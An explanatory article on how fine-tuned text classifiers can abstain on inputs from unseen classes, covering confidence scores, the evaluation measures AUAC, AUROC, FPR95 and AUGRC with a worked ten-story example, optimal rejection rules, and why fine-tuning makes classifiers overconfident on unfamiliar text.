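# Teaching text classifiers to abstain on unseen classes by training on generated examples

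## What does it mean for a text classifier to abstain, and how is success measured?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Its builders choose a list of classes, collect labelled examples of each, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model then assigns every text it receives to one of those classes, even when the text belongs to none of them. Such texts are common. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of news about COVID-19, which no topic classifier trained before December 2019 could have had a class for. Similarly, a travel chatbot that recognises "book flight" and "check weather" will eventually be asked to play music.

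A text classifier abstains when it withholds its answer and leaves the text to a person or a slower system. Engineers have worked on this "reject option" since the 1950s. Abstaining on unseen classes is difficult because the classifier must react differently to unfamiliar text, but all its training text is familiar. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) proposed using a large language model, a program trained to continue text, to write examples of classes missing from the training data. The classifier then learns to be less confident on these examples than on real training examples. Judging whether this helps takes some care, because the usual measures of success can give conflicting results for the same classifier.

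### From probabilities to a refusal

A news classifier trained on World, Sports and Sci/Tech stories has those three as its known classes. A story about a hotel chain appointing a new chief executive belongs to Business, which is a novel class for this classifier because it is absent from the training data but appears at test time. Xu and colleagues built this case from AGNews, a collection of news items in four classes, by holding one class back from training.

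For each known class $k$ the classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the hotel story logits of 1 for World, −1 for Sports and 3 for Sci/Tech. Their exponentials are 2.72, 0.37 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 11.7%, 1.6% and 86.7%. These three probabilities add up to 100% whatever the story is about, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these".

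The largest of these probabilities, 86.7%, is the maximum softmax probability, or MaxProb, and serves as the classifier's confidence. The classifier answers if its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. It therefore abstains on the hotel story at a threshold of 0.9 but labels it Sci/Tech at 0.8. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier answers, and it never increases as the threshold rises.

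MaxProb is a poor estimate of the chance that a classifier's answer is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and then gave it posts from the other five. Its average MaxProb on them was 65%, though every answer it could give was wrong. MaxProb is still useful for abstention because posts on known subjects tended to score even higher, and abstention depends only on how inputs rank. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, say the same of confidence scores in general: they have to rank inputs coherently, but their absolute values don't matter. For example, a classifier that gave 99% to every known story and 95% to every novel one would be extremely overconfident, but a threshold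 of 97% would make it abstain on all the novel stories and none of the known ones. Finding such a threshold is a separate problem, however, because, as Costache and colleagues note, nobody can estimate beforehand what share of the inputs will be novel.

### Three tasks with one threshold

A classifier might abstain because it may well pick the wrong class or because none of its classes is right. A story about a government's space programme could go under World or Sci/Tech, while the hotel story fits none of the three classes. For a long time, separate groups of researchers worked on these two problems.

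Selective classification deals with likely errors. It assumes that all inputs come from the same source as the training data, which makes them in-distribution (ID), and tries to keep wrong answers rare without abstaining too often. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection deals with inputs from a different source. It asks only whether an input is foreign, and whether the classifier would have labelled a known story correctly does not enter into it. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, set the two beside their combination, for which they also derive the best possible rejection rule:

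| Task | Quantity to minimise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selective classification | chance that an ID input gets a wrong answer | share of ID inputs rejected |
| OOD detection | chance that an OOD input gets any answer | share of ID inputs rejected |
| Both at once | weighted sum of the two chances above | share of all inputs rejected |

The weight in the bottom row measures how bad it is to answer a foreign input compared with mislabelling a familiar one. When the foreign inputs come from novel classes, Xu and colleagues call the combined task open-set selective classification. The classifier has to label World, Sports and Sci/Tech stories correctly while abstaining on business stories and on any story it would probably mislabel.

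Selective classification and OOD detection can judge the same output differently. Suppose a classifier gives low confidence to a Sci/Tech story that it would have filed under World. Selective classification counts this as a success because the classifier would have been wrong, but OOD detection counts it as an error because the story belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. A method that does well at one task also may not do well at the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel scored MaxProb on both, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On newsgroup posts, it scored 89 at detecting errors and 75 at detecting unseen subjects. On Reuters stories, with 40 subjects known and 12 held out, it scored 91 and 95.

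### Ways of being foreign

"Out-of-distribution" covers too much to be useful without some subdivision. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features carry information about the label. Background features are statistically independent of it. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic, since it points to a positive verdict, while the word "movie" is background. A background shift changes the second group: a classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews, and its labels still apply. A semantic shift brings in classes that the training data did not have. The hotel story is a semantic shift of a fairly pure kind, with the same newswire style and a new subject. (Work on images usually says "covariate shift" where Arora and colleagues say background shift, as *Beyond Binary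 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does.)

The distinction matters because some detectors handle one kind of shift better than the other. Arora and colleagues compared MaxProb, taken from a fine-tuned classifier, with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on the familiar data predicts a text. They used the same score, on which chance is 50. MaxProb did better on semantic shift. It scored 78.9 against 60.2 for perplexity when the five largest classes of a news collection were treated as known and the other 36 as novel, and 88.8 against 75.4 on Wikipedia topics. Perplexity did better in nearly every test of background shift, often by a wide margin. For a classifier trained on short film reviews and tested on Yelp's reviews of businesses, perplexity scored 98.7 and MaxProb 57.5.

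The score of 57.5 is less bad than it looks, because the film-review classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% it managed on film reviews. Its confidence was justified, and abstaining would have discarded correct answers. This reasoning doesn't apply to novel classes, where any label the classifier gives is wrong.

A second pair of terms describes how far a foreign input is from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) call an input near-OOD if it comes from the same domain as the training data but from different classes, and far-OOD if it comes from another domain. The hotel story is near-OOD for the news classifier, and a Python exercise would be far-OOD. Usage varies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) also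 counts background shifts as near-OOD.

Near-OOD inputs are generally harder to detect, according to Abbas and colleagues, as one would expect, but this does not always hold for MaxProb. In their experiments with a toxic-comment classifier, MaxProb scored 65.8 on one near-OOD dataset and 41.1, worse than chance, on school mathematics problems. This is less surprising given the Yelp case, where a change of domain hardly affected MaxProb.

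### Ten stories, worked by hand

Suppose the news classifier receives ten stories, eight from known classes and two from Business. The table lists them from highest to lowest confidence. The last column gives the accuracy if the classifier answers on the story in that row and all those above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Rank | True class | Answer | MaxProb | Right? | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
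| 1 | Sports | Sports | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 1/1 = 100% |
| 2 | World | World | 0.98 | yes | 20% | 2/2 = 100% |
| 3 | **Business** | Sci/Tech | 0.97 | no | 30% | 2/3 = 66.7% |
| 4 | Sports | Sports | 0.95 | yes | 40% | 3/4 = 75.0% |
| 5 | Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech | 0.93 | yes | 50% | 4/5 = 80.0% |
| 6 | World | World | 0.90 | yes | 60% | 5/6 = 83.3% |
| 7 | Sci/Tech | World | 0.81 | no | 70% | 5/7 = 71.4% |
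| 8 | World | World | 0.74 | yes | 80% | 6/8 = 75.0% |
| 9 | **Business** | World | 0.62 | no | 90% | 6/9 = 66.7% |
| 10 | Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech | 0.51 | yes | 100% | 7/10 = 70.0% |

The accuracy-coverage curve plots the last column against coverage, and the AUAC is the area under that curve. Xu and colleagues use the AUAC as their main measure, counting every answer on a novel-class input as wrong. For a finite test set, the simplest way to calculate the area is to average the column, which gives 78.8% here.

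The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the score used in all the comparisons above, does not depend on the labels the classifier assigns. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input. Eight known stories and two business stories make 16 pairs. Two known stories rank above the business story at rank 3, and seven rank above the one at rank 9. Nine of the 16 pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 56.3%.

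Changing the list shows how the two measures differ. If the classifier had labelled the Sci/Tech story at rank 7 correctly, with the same confidence, the AUAC would rise to 83.6% and the AUROC would not change. If both business stories moved to the bottom, the AUROC would be 100%, but the AUAC would be only 90.4%, because the mislabelled Sci/Tech story would still rank above two correct ones. Moving that story below all seven correct answers as well would raise the AUAC only to 93.5%, because at full coverage the classifier has to answer every item, and three of its ten answers are wrong.

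FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Accepting seven of the eight known stories is only 87.5%, so the threshold must fall below 0.51 to accept the eighth. That also accepts both business stories, so FPR95 is 100%. One known story with very low confidence is enough to cause this. Similarly, on real data, when Abbas and colleagues' toxicity classifier was tested against Python exercises, MaxProb had a respectable AUROC of 78.5% but an FPR95 of 100%, because the least confident 5% of the familiar comments ranked below practically every exercise.

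FPR95 has two definitions, which matters when comparing papers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the one just given. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs and count the ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. In the ten-story example, catching both business stories means declining every story with a score of 0.97 or below, including six of the eight known ones, so the same ranking has an FPR95 of 75% under this definition. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two definitions without explanation.

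The area under the curve also depends on how it is calculated. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the curve's points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range, which starts at one input rather than zero. This method gives an AUAC of 78.1% for the ten stories, compared with 70.3% without the division. The differences shrink on test sets with thousands of inputs, but close comparisons are safe only between areas calculated the same way.

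### How the mix of inputs moves the AUAC

If each business story in the table were matched by another with practically the same confidence, four of the twelve stories would be novel. The classifier would be unchanged and the AUROC would stay at 56.3% (18 of 32 pairs), but the AUAC would drop from 78.8% to 68.1%. Without the business stories, it would rise to 94.6%.

A useful reference point is a classifier whose confidence is random. Whatever its coverage, the inputs it answers on are then a random sample of all the inputs, and its expected accuracy is the accuracy on the whole test set. The curve is flat, at a height of

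$$(1 - \text{novel share}) \times \text{ID accuracy}.$$

For the ten stories, this is 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%. The classifier's 78.8% is about nine points above the result for random confidence and nearly fifteen below the 93.5% for a perfect ranking.

The best possible value depends on the mix too. Write $q$ for the height of the flat curve. A perfect ranking puts all the right answers first, so accuracy stays at 100% up to coverage $q$ and then falls as $q$ divided by coverage. The area for a large test set comes to $q(1 - \ln q)$. With an ID accuracy of 96%, which is typical of the classifiers that Xu and colleagues trained, the range looks like this:

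| Novel share | AUAC, random confidence | AUAC, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 86.4% | 99.0% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 83.2% |
| 80% | 19.2% | 50.9% |

An AUAC of 85% would be worse than random confidence in the second row and impossible to reach in the fourth, so an AUAC is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test inputs were novel.

TACRED, one of the four datasets in Xu and colleagues' paper, tests whether a classifier can name the relation between two entities in a sentence. After ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier had a high AUAC of 89.6% but an AUROC of only 46.3%, which means that in just over half of comparisons between a novel and a known relation, it was more confident on the novel one. Both scores are possible if novel inputs are scarce. With an AUROC that close to chance, the accuracy-coverage curve should be nearly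 flat, and an ID accuracy of 95% then implies that roughly a tenth of the inputs or fewer were novel. The paper's appendix puts the share at about 80%, but that cannot describe the test set behind the 89.6%, because even a flawless classifier could not exceed an AUAC of 52% with that many novel inputs.

The AUROC is the same whether foreign inputs make up half the traffic or a thousandth of it, though the practical consequences differ enormously. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report a second area based on precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are foreign. On the held-out newsgroups, the AUROC was 75% and the precision-based area was 45%, compared with 16% for a random detector on the latter measure.

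### An objection to averaging accuracy

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that areas of this kind are badly constructed. They mainly criticize the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where risk is the error rate among the answered inputs, but they explicitly extend the objection to accuracy-based areas. Since risk is one minus accuracy, the AURC is one minus the AUAC.

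The trouble lies in the denominators. An error at rank 3 makes up a third of the answers at 30% coverage, a quarter at 40%, and so on down to a tenth at full coverage. In a test set of $N$ inputs, an error at rank $t^*$ lowers the AUAC by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=t^*}^{N}\frac{1}{t}.$$

In the ten-story example, the business story at rank 3 lowers the score by 14.3 points, the mislabelled story at rank 7 by 4.8, and the business story at rank 9 by 2.1. Together they account for the whole gap between 78.8% and 100%. The imbalance between high-ranked and low-ranked errors grows with the test set. Among a thousand inputs, an error at the top lowers the score about eleven times as much as one halfway down.

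Because the AUAC weights the top of the ranking so heavily, it can be higher for the worse of two rankings. A natural way to judge how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is to count pairs again, this time pairing each right answer with each error. Traub and colleagues call the result the failure AUROC. In the original list, 13 of the 21 pairs are in the right order. If the three errors move from ranks 3, 7 and 9 to ranks 5, 6 and 7, only 12 pairs are in the right order and overall accuracy is still 70%, but the AUAC rises from 78.8% to 80.3%.

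Their replacement keeps the denominator fixed. Generalised risk is the share of *all* inputs that the classifier both answers and gets wrong, whereas ordinary risk is the share of *answered* inputs that it gets wrong. The average of generalised risk over every coverage is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), for which lower is better. In the ten-story list, generalised risk is zero for the first two ranks, 10% from rank 3, 20% from rank 7 and 30% from rank 9, which averages to 14%. Each error now adds an amount proportional to the number of ranks from its own position to the bottom: 8, 4 and 2 percentage points for the three errors. The rearranged list scores 15%, so it is worse by AUGRC as well as by failure AUROC.

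With $a$ for overall accuracy, the new measure has a closed form:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

It equals the chance that, of two inputs drawn at random, the first is an error and has higher confidence than the second. For the ten stories, the formula gives 12.5% instead of 14%. The difference comes from how the steps between coverage points are handled, and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that this choice alone can change which of two classifiers scores better.

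The objection matters in practice, at least for images. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets, and on five of them the top three changed when they replaced the AURC with the AUGRC. On one dataset, the AURC ranked a method above a rival that was better both at classifying and at ranking its errors, because the rival had made a handful of very confident mistakes out of 446. The images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or wrongly labeled. News labels can be ambiguous too. A report on a software company's earnings could reasonably go under Business or Sci/Tech, but if it is labeled Business and a classifier confidently predicts Sci/Tech, the AUAC penalizes that as one of the worst kinds of mistake.

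Switching to the AUGRC would only partly help, though. It also depends on the share of novel inputs, since random confidence gives an AUGRC of half the overall error rate, which rises with that share. When two methods have the same accuracy, their AUGRCs differ only if their failure AUROCs do. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that the AUGRC therefore cannot serve as an independent check on the failure AUROC. Comparisons of training with and without generated examples come close to this case, because the generated examples are meant to leave accuracy on known classes unchanged.

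Researchers currently use both areas. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports the AURC and the AUGRC together. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, reports the AURC and the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. If you know how often the classifier will have to answer, the risk at a fixed coverage is the easiest measure to justify, and it can reverse the ranking given by either area. At 40% coverage, the original list of ten stories has one wrong answer in four and the rearranged list has none. At 80% coverage, the original has two wrong answers in eight and the rearranged list has three.

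## Why is a fine-tuned classifier confident about classes it has never seen?

Most current text classifiers start as a pre-trained language model, a network that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. Engineers add an output layer with one logit per known class, then fine-tune the whole network by training it further on labelled examples. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 90%, 0.010 at 99%, and zero only at 100%, so training keeps pushing up the classifier's confidence on stories from known classes.

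This explains why confidence is high in general, but not why it is high on the hotel story. In principle, a network could give 99% to known stories and an even 33% per class to everything else. Researchers have offered several reasons why this doesn't happen. The softmax function discards information about unknown classes in every classifier of the kind described so far. A theorem about network geometry covers inputs extremely far from the training data. Fine-tuning also removes features that could reveal a foreign text, but mainly those that reveal a change of domain.

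### What the softmax leaves out

Suppose a classifier has two known classes, and test inputs may also belong to a third class that it never saw. Here are the true class probabilities for two inputs:

| Input | Known class 1 | Known class 2 | Unknown class | MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Input A almost certainly deserves an answer, and input B almost certainly doesn't. But every training example belongs to a known class, so what the classifier learns is the probability of each class *given that the text belongs to one of the known ones*. Writing $P_{\text{te}}$ for probabilities among the test inputs and $P_{\text{in}}$ for probabilities in the training distribution, this is

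$$P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{te}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{te}}(\text{known} \mid x)}.$$

For B, the division is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. A classifier with unlimited training data and perfect optimisation would still give A and B the same output. The probabilities match for every class, so replacing MaxProb with another function of the softmax output, such as the gap between the top two classes, doesn't help. The raw logits might differ, but cross-entropy does not control their overall level, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

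Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores based on the softmax confuse doubt about which known label is right with doubt about whether the input is familiar. The image classifiers they tested had low confidence on photographs of several objects, where more than one label may be correct, even though these photographs came from the same collection as the training data. The AUROC for separating them from images of unseen classes was only about 60%.

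They also tested a BART language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its FPR95 was above 95% on sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and above 92% on those from QNLI. The SNLI result is less alarming because SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model's answers may well have been right, as with the Yelp reviews in the previous section. QNLI is a better test because its task is to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question, which the three labels don't fit.

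Normalisation makes high confidence on a novel class possible, but it doesn't make it typical. If B's true probabilities had been 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, its MaxProb would have been 0.5, and the classifier would have abstained at an ordinary threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's better-than-chance results on held-out subjects suggest that, for novel texts, the remaining probability is often divided among the known classes. Normalisation also doesn't explain why a classifier would be *more* confident on novel inputs than on known ones, as happened with TACRED, because that depends on which features the network uses.

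### The best possible rule

If the true probabilities were available, when should a classifier abstain? Narasimhan and colleagues derived the answer for the combined task of avoiding errors and rejecting foreign inputs. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of abstaining on a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of answering a foreign one, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of mislabelling a familiar one. The best classifier picks the most probable known class but abstains whenever

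$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\left(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

The left side is the expected loss from answering and the right side is the loss from abstaining, both relative to how common the text is in the training distribution. The first term on the left covers the risk of a wrong label. The second covers the risk that the text is foreign, through the density ratio $P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$, which compares how likely the text is under the foreign and training distributions. The rule always rejects a text that could never occur in the training distribution.

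Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for abstaining on an input from a known class, 0.5 for mislabelling one, and 0.3 for answering on an input from the unknown class. If half of all test inputs come from the unknown class, the density ratio is 0 for A and 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 for B. The expected penalty for answering is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A, which is below the 0.2 penalty for abstaining, so the classifier answers. For B it is 0.05 + 0.3 × 9 = 2.75, so the classifier abstains. The term based on MaxProb is 0.05 in both cases, so the decisions differ only because of the density ratio.

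Two older rules are special cases. If foreign inputs carry no cost ($c_{\text{out}} = 0$), the density ratio drops out and the classifier abstains when

$$1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) > \frac{c_{\text{in}}}{1 - c_{\text{in}}}.$$

This is Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. Chow. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$, the classifier abstains whenever MaxProb is below 0.75. A fixed threshold on MaxProb is therefore exactly right for catching likely errors if every input is familiar and the probabilities are accurate. If instead mislabelling carries no penalty ($c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$), the MaxProb term drops out and the classifier abstains when the density ratio exceeds $c_{\text{in}}/(1 - c_{\text{in}})$.

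For novel classes, the density-ratio rule has a surprising form. Rearranging the normalisation formula gives

$$P_{\text{te}}(\text{unknown} \mid x) = 1 - \frac{\max_y P_{\text{te}}(y \mid x)}{\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)},$$

where both maxima run over the known classes. For B, this is 1 − 0.09/0.9 = 0.9, as it should be. Suppose the best policy is to abstain when the unknown class has a probability above one half. That is equivalent to abstaining when MaxProb is *higher* than twice the true probability of the top known class. The limit is 0.18 for B, which its MaxProb of 0.9 exceeds, and 1.8 for A, which no probability can exceed.

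Narasimhan and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of the usual practice of abstaining when MaxProb is low. Still, rejecting a classifier's most confident answers would be a mistake, because the limit is different for each input and depends on a true probability that nobody can observe. The result does show that a high MaxProb may come from strong evidence for a known class or from division by a very small number.

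They also prove that for any fixed MaxProb threshold, there is a case in which it makes the wrong decision on every input. Suppose there are three known classes and they are equally likely for every text. MaxProb is then always 1/3, whether the unknown class has a probability of 1% or 99%. A threshold of 0.3 makes the classifier answer everything, which is wrong if the unknown class has 99%. A threshold of 0.5 makes it abstain on everything, which is wrong if the unknown class has 1%. (The printed proof has "accept" and "reject" the wrong way round, but the argument works once they are swapped.)

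This proof is a weaker objection to MaxProb than it seems. With three classes, MaxProb can never fall below 1/3, so a threshold of 0.3 would never reject anything. Abstaining when three labels are equally likely is wrong only if the sole aim is to detect novelty. In open-set selective classification, abstaining would usually be sensible, because the classifier would otherwise mislabel two in three such texts from known classes. Inputs A and B are a stronger objection, because no threshold can separate them, even though the classifier should answer one and abstain on the other under any reasonable weighting of errors and abstentions.

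### Why more of the same data doesn't help

The optimal rule requires $P_{\text{out}}(x)$, the distribution of foreign inputs. A training set of World, Sports and Sci/Tech stories contains no information about it. A classifier trained on those stories could later receive business stories, recipes or court judgments, and the density ratio for the hotel story would be different in each case.

Adding more stories from the known classes makes the estimate of $P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)$ more accurate, but for input B the accurate value is 0.9. Methods that train several classifiers and treat disagreement as a sign of novelty have the same problem, because with enough data the classifiers all agree. Li and colleagues showed this on images with a Bayesian output layer, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights. As they added training data for three known classes, the layer became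 worse at detecting images from outside those classes, and its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier.

Modelling the familiar texts themselves, rather than their labels, can identify rare texts, which might be foreign, but it supplies only the denominator of the density ratio. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve around 0, and foreign inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers −3 and 3 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a perfect model of the familiar data gives them the same score. Yet 3 is about 55 times as likely to occur among foreign inputs as among familiar ones, while −3 is about 3,000 times less likely. Ranking inputs by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly centres the familiar data far to the left of 0 gives 92.1%, the best achievable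 score, because it ranks larger numbers as more likely to be foreign.

The missing numerator has to come from an assumption or from other data, such as the text that a language model saw before fine-tuning. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare the probability that a pre-trained language model gives a text with the probability from a copy fine-tuned on familiar text. The pre-trained model stands in for $P_{\text{out}}$ and the fine-tuned copy for $P_{\text{in}}$, so their ratio approximates the density ratio. They found the ratio effective for detecting foreign inputs, including questions outside a question-answering system's subject. The approximation assumes that foreign inputs resemble general text. Business stories in a stream of news might not, since they look much more like other news than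 like the average web page.

Methods such as Outlier Exposure also train on examples from outside the known classes, and how well this works depends on the examples. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for everything else. At test time, the classifier put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, in image experiments by Narasimhan and colleagues, a method that learned the density ratio from outside images often did best when those images came from the same source as the test images from unseen classes. When they came from a different source, it often did worse than methods that used no outside images.

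### Confidence far from the data

High confidence on strange inputs must come from the rest of the network, because the softmax doesn't force it. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It proves that, in almost every direction, confidence in some class approaches 100% as the input moves ever further from the origin.

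The proof relies on each unit being linear on either side of zero. A network of such units therefore divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Because there are finitely many regions, an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens without limit. If two logits grow at rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per step, the gap is 2 after ten steps, which gives a confidence of 88%, and 10 after fifty steps, which gives 99.995%.

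The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in the final region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. They note that temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant, can't solve the problem. If the logits are divided by ten, the input just has to move ten times as far to reach the same confidence.

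A radial basis function network also uses a softmax and cross-entropy training, but its confidence falls where there is no data. It scores each class by how close the input is to stored training examples, and the influence of each example fades rapidly with distance. Far from all of them, every score is close to zero, so the softmax gives each of $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$.

This theorem explains little of the hotel story, although it is often invoked to explain overconfidence in general, because it concerns inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly even to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Text inputs are limited too. A text classifier looks up a fixed vector for each word or word fragment and accepts only a limited number of them, so it has a finite, though astronomically large, number of possible inputs.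 The text classifiers in this field are also mostly not ReLU networks. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pre-trained language models, have smooth activation functions and repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard size, which prevents the kind of growth the proof needs.

Above all, a near-OOD text such as the hotel story is not far from the training data in any sense, and the network's vector for it may lie among those of the known stories. The weaker point that still carries over is that the classifier extrapolates from its training data when an input is unfamiliar, and nothing in ordinary training makes its confidence fall to $1/K$.

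### Measuring distance inside the network

If logits are unreliable on unfamiliar text, one alternative is to use the layer before them, which represents each text $x$ as a vector of several hundred numbers, $h(x)$, often called its features. Familiar texts should have vectors close to those of the training examples. Two ways of measuring closeness are common.

The Mahalanobis distance compares the vector with the average vector $\mu_c$ of each known class and takes the smallest result:

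$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the training vectors vary in each direction. Dividing by it gives a deviation more weight in directions where they hardly vary. A deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance where the variance is 4, but 2²/0.25 = 16 where it is 0.25.

The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the new text to its $k$-th closest training example, after all vectors are scaled to length one. It requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. With either score, a larger distance means lower confidence.

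Neither distance divides by a total over the known classes, so both can show that a text is far from every known class. But a distance can only reflect features that the network computes, and training rewards only features that help separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier could separate cats from vehicles without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of just 53.7%.

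A classifier can also have features that distinguish unseen classes but are obscured by its other features. In larger image classifiers, keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from foreign images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, choosing those directions required having the foreign images, and the best directions for one set of foreign images worked poorly for others.

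### What fine-tuning does to the features

Pre-trained language models are trained on text about far more than three news topics, so their features should distinguish many kinds of text before fine-tuning. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested whether those features worked better without fine-tuning. They applied both distance scores to the pre-trained RoBERTa's vectors and compared the results with those from versions fine-tuned for ten epochs, or passes through the training data.

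One version of RoBERTa was fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy. Another first continued RoBERTa's original training, predicting hidden words, on text from the task. A third added a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of texts that share a label. In one experiment, the familiar data were newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar data were sentence pairs from RTE, a logical inference dataset. In another, both came from the same collection of news stories, with some categories held out as novel.

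| Training | RTE pairs accepted (FPR95, Mahalanobis) | Held-out news categories (AUROC, nearest neighbour) | Held-out news categories (AUROC, Mahalanobis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 81.6% | 55.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 28.5% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Continued pre-training, then cross-entropy | 35.2% | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| Cross-entropy with contrastive loss | 24.8% | 92.5% | 87.7% |

Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa separated the RTE pairs from the newsgroup posts perfectly, while the best fine-tuned version accepted about a quarter of them. With held-out news categories, the order reversed, and fine-tuning raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC by about 11 points. (The paper gives identical figures for cross-entropy with and without the contrastive loss on the held-out categories, though the two models differed clearly in accuracy. One row may be a copying error, but the remaining version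 shows the same reversal.)

The positions of the vectors explain both results. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa placed all the newsgroup posts in one tight cluster. The average vectors of different subjects were only 1.5 degrees apart, and a text from another domain fell well outside the cluster. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy split the cluster into one per subject, with centres about 91 degrees apart. This helps classification but leaves wide gaps between clusters, and the foreign sentence pairs fell into those gaps, closer to familiar posts than before. A held-out news category started out mixed with the known categories in the single cluster, and fine-tuning separated it from them.

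More fine-tuning made the first problem worse. For the version with continued pre-training, the AUROC on RTE fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early as a compromise. Training only an output layer preserves RoBERTa's original features, but the resulting classifier reached just 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

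A broader comparison from the same year found the same pattern. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, used RoBERTa on four pairs of datasets with a background shift and four with novel classes, including AGNews. These are the average AUROCs:

| Confidence score | Background shift | Novel classes |
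|---|---|---|
| MaxProb, fine-tuned | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 72.3% | 88.5% |
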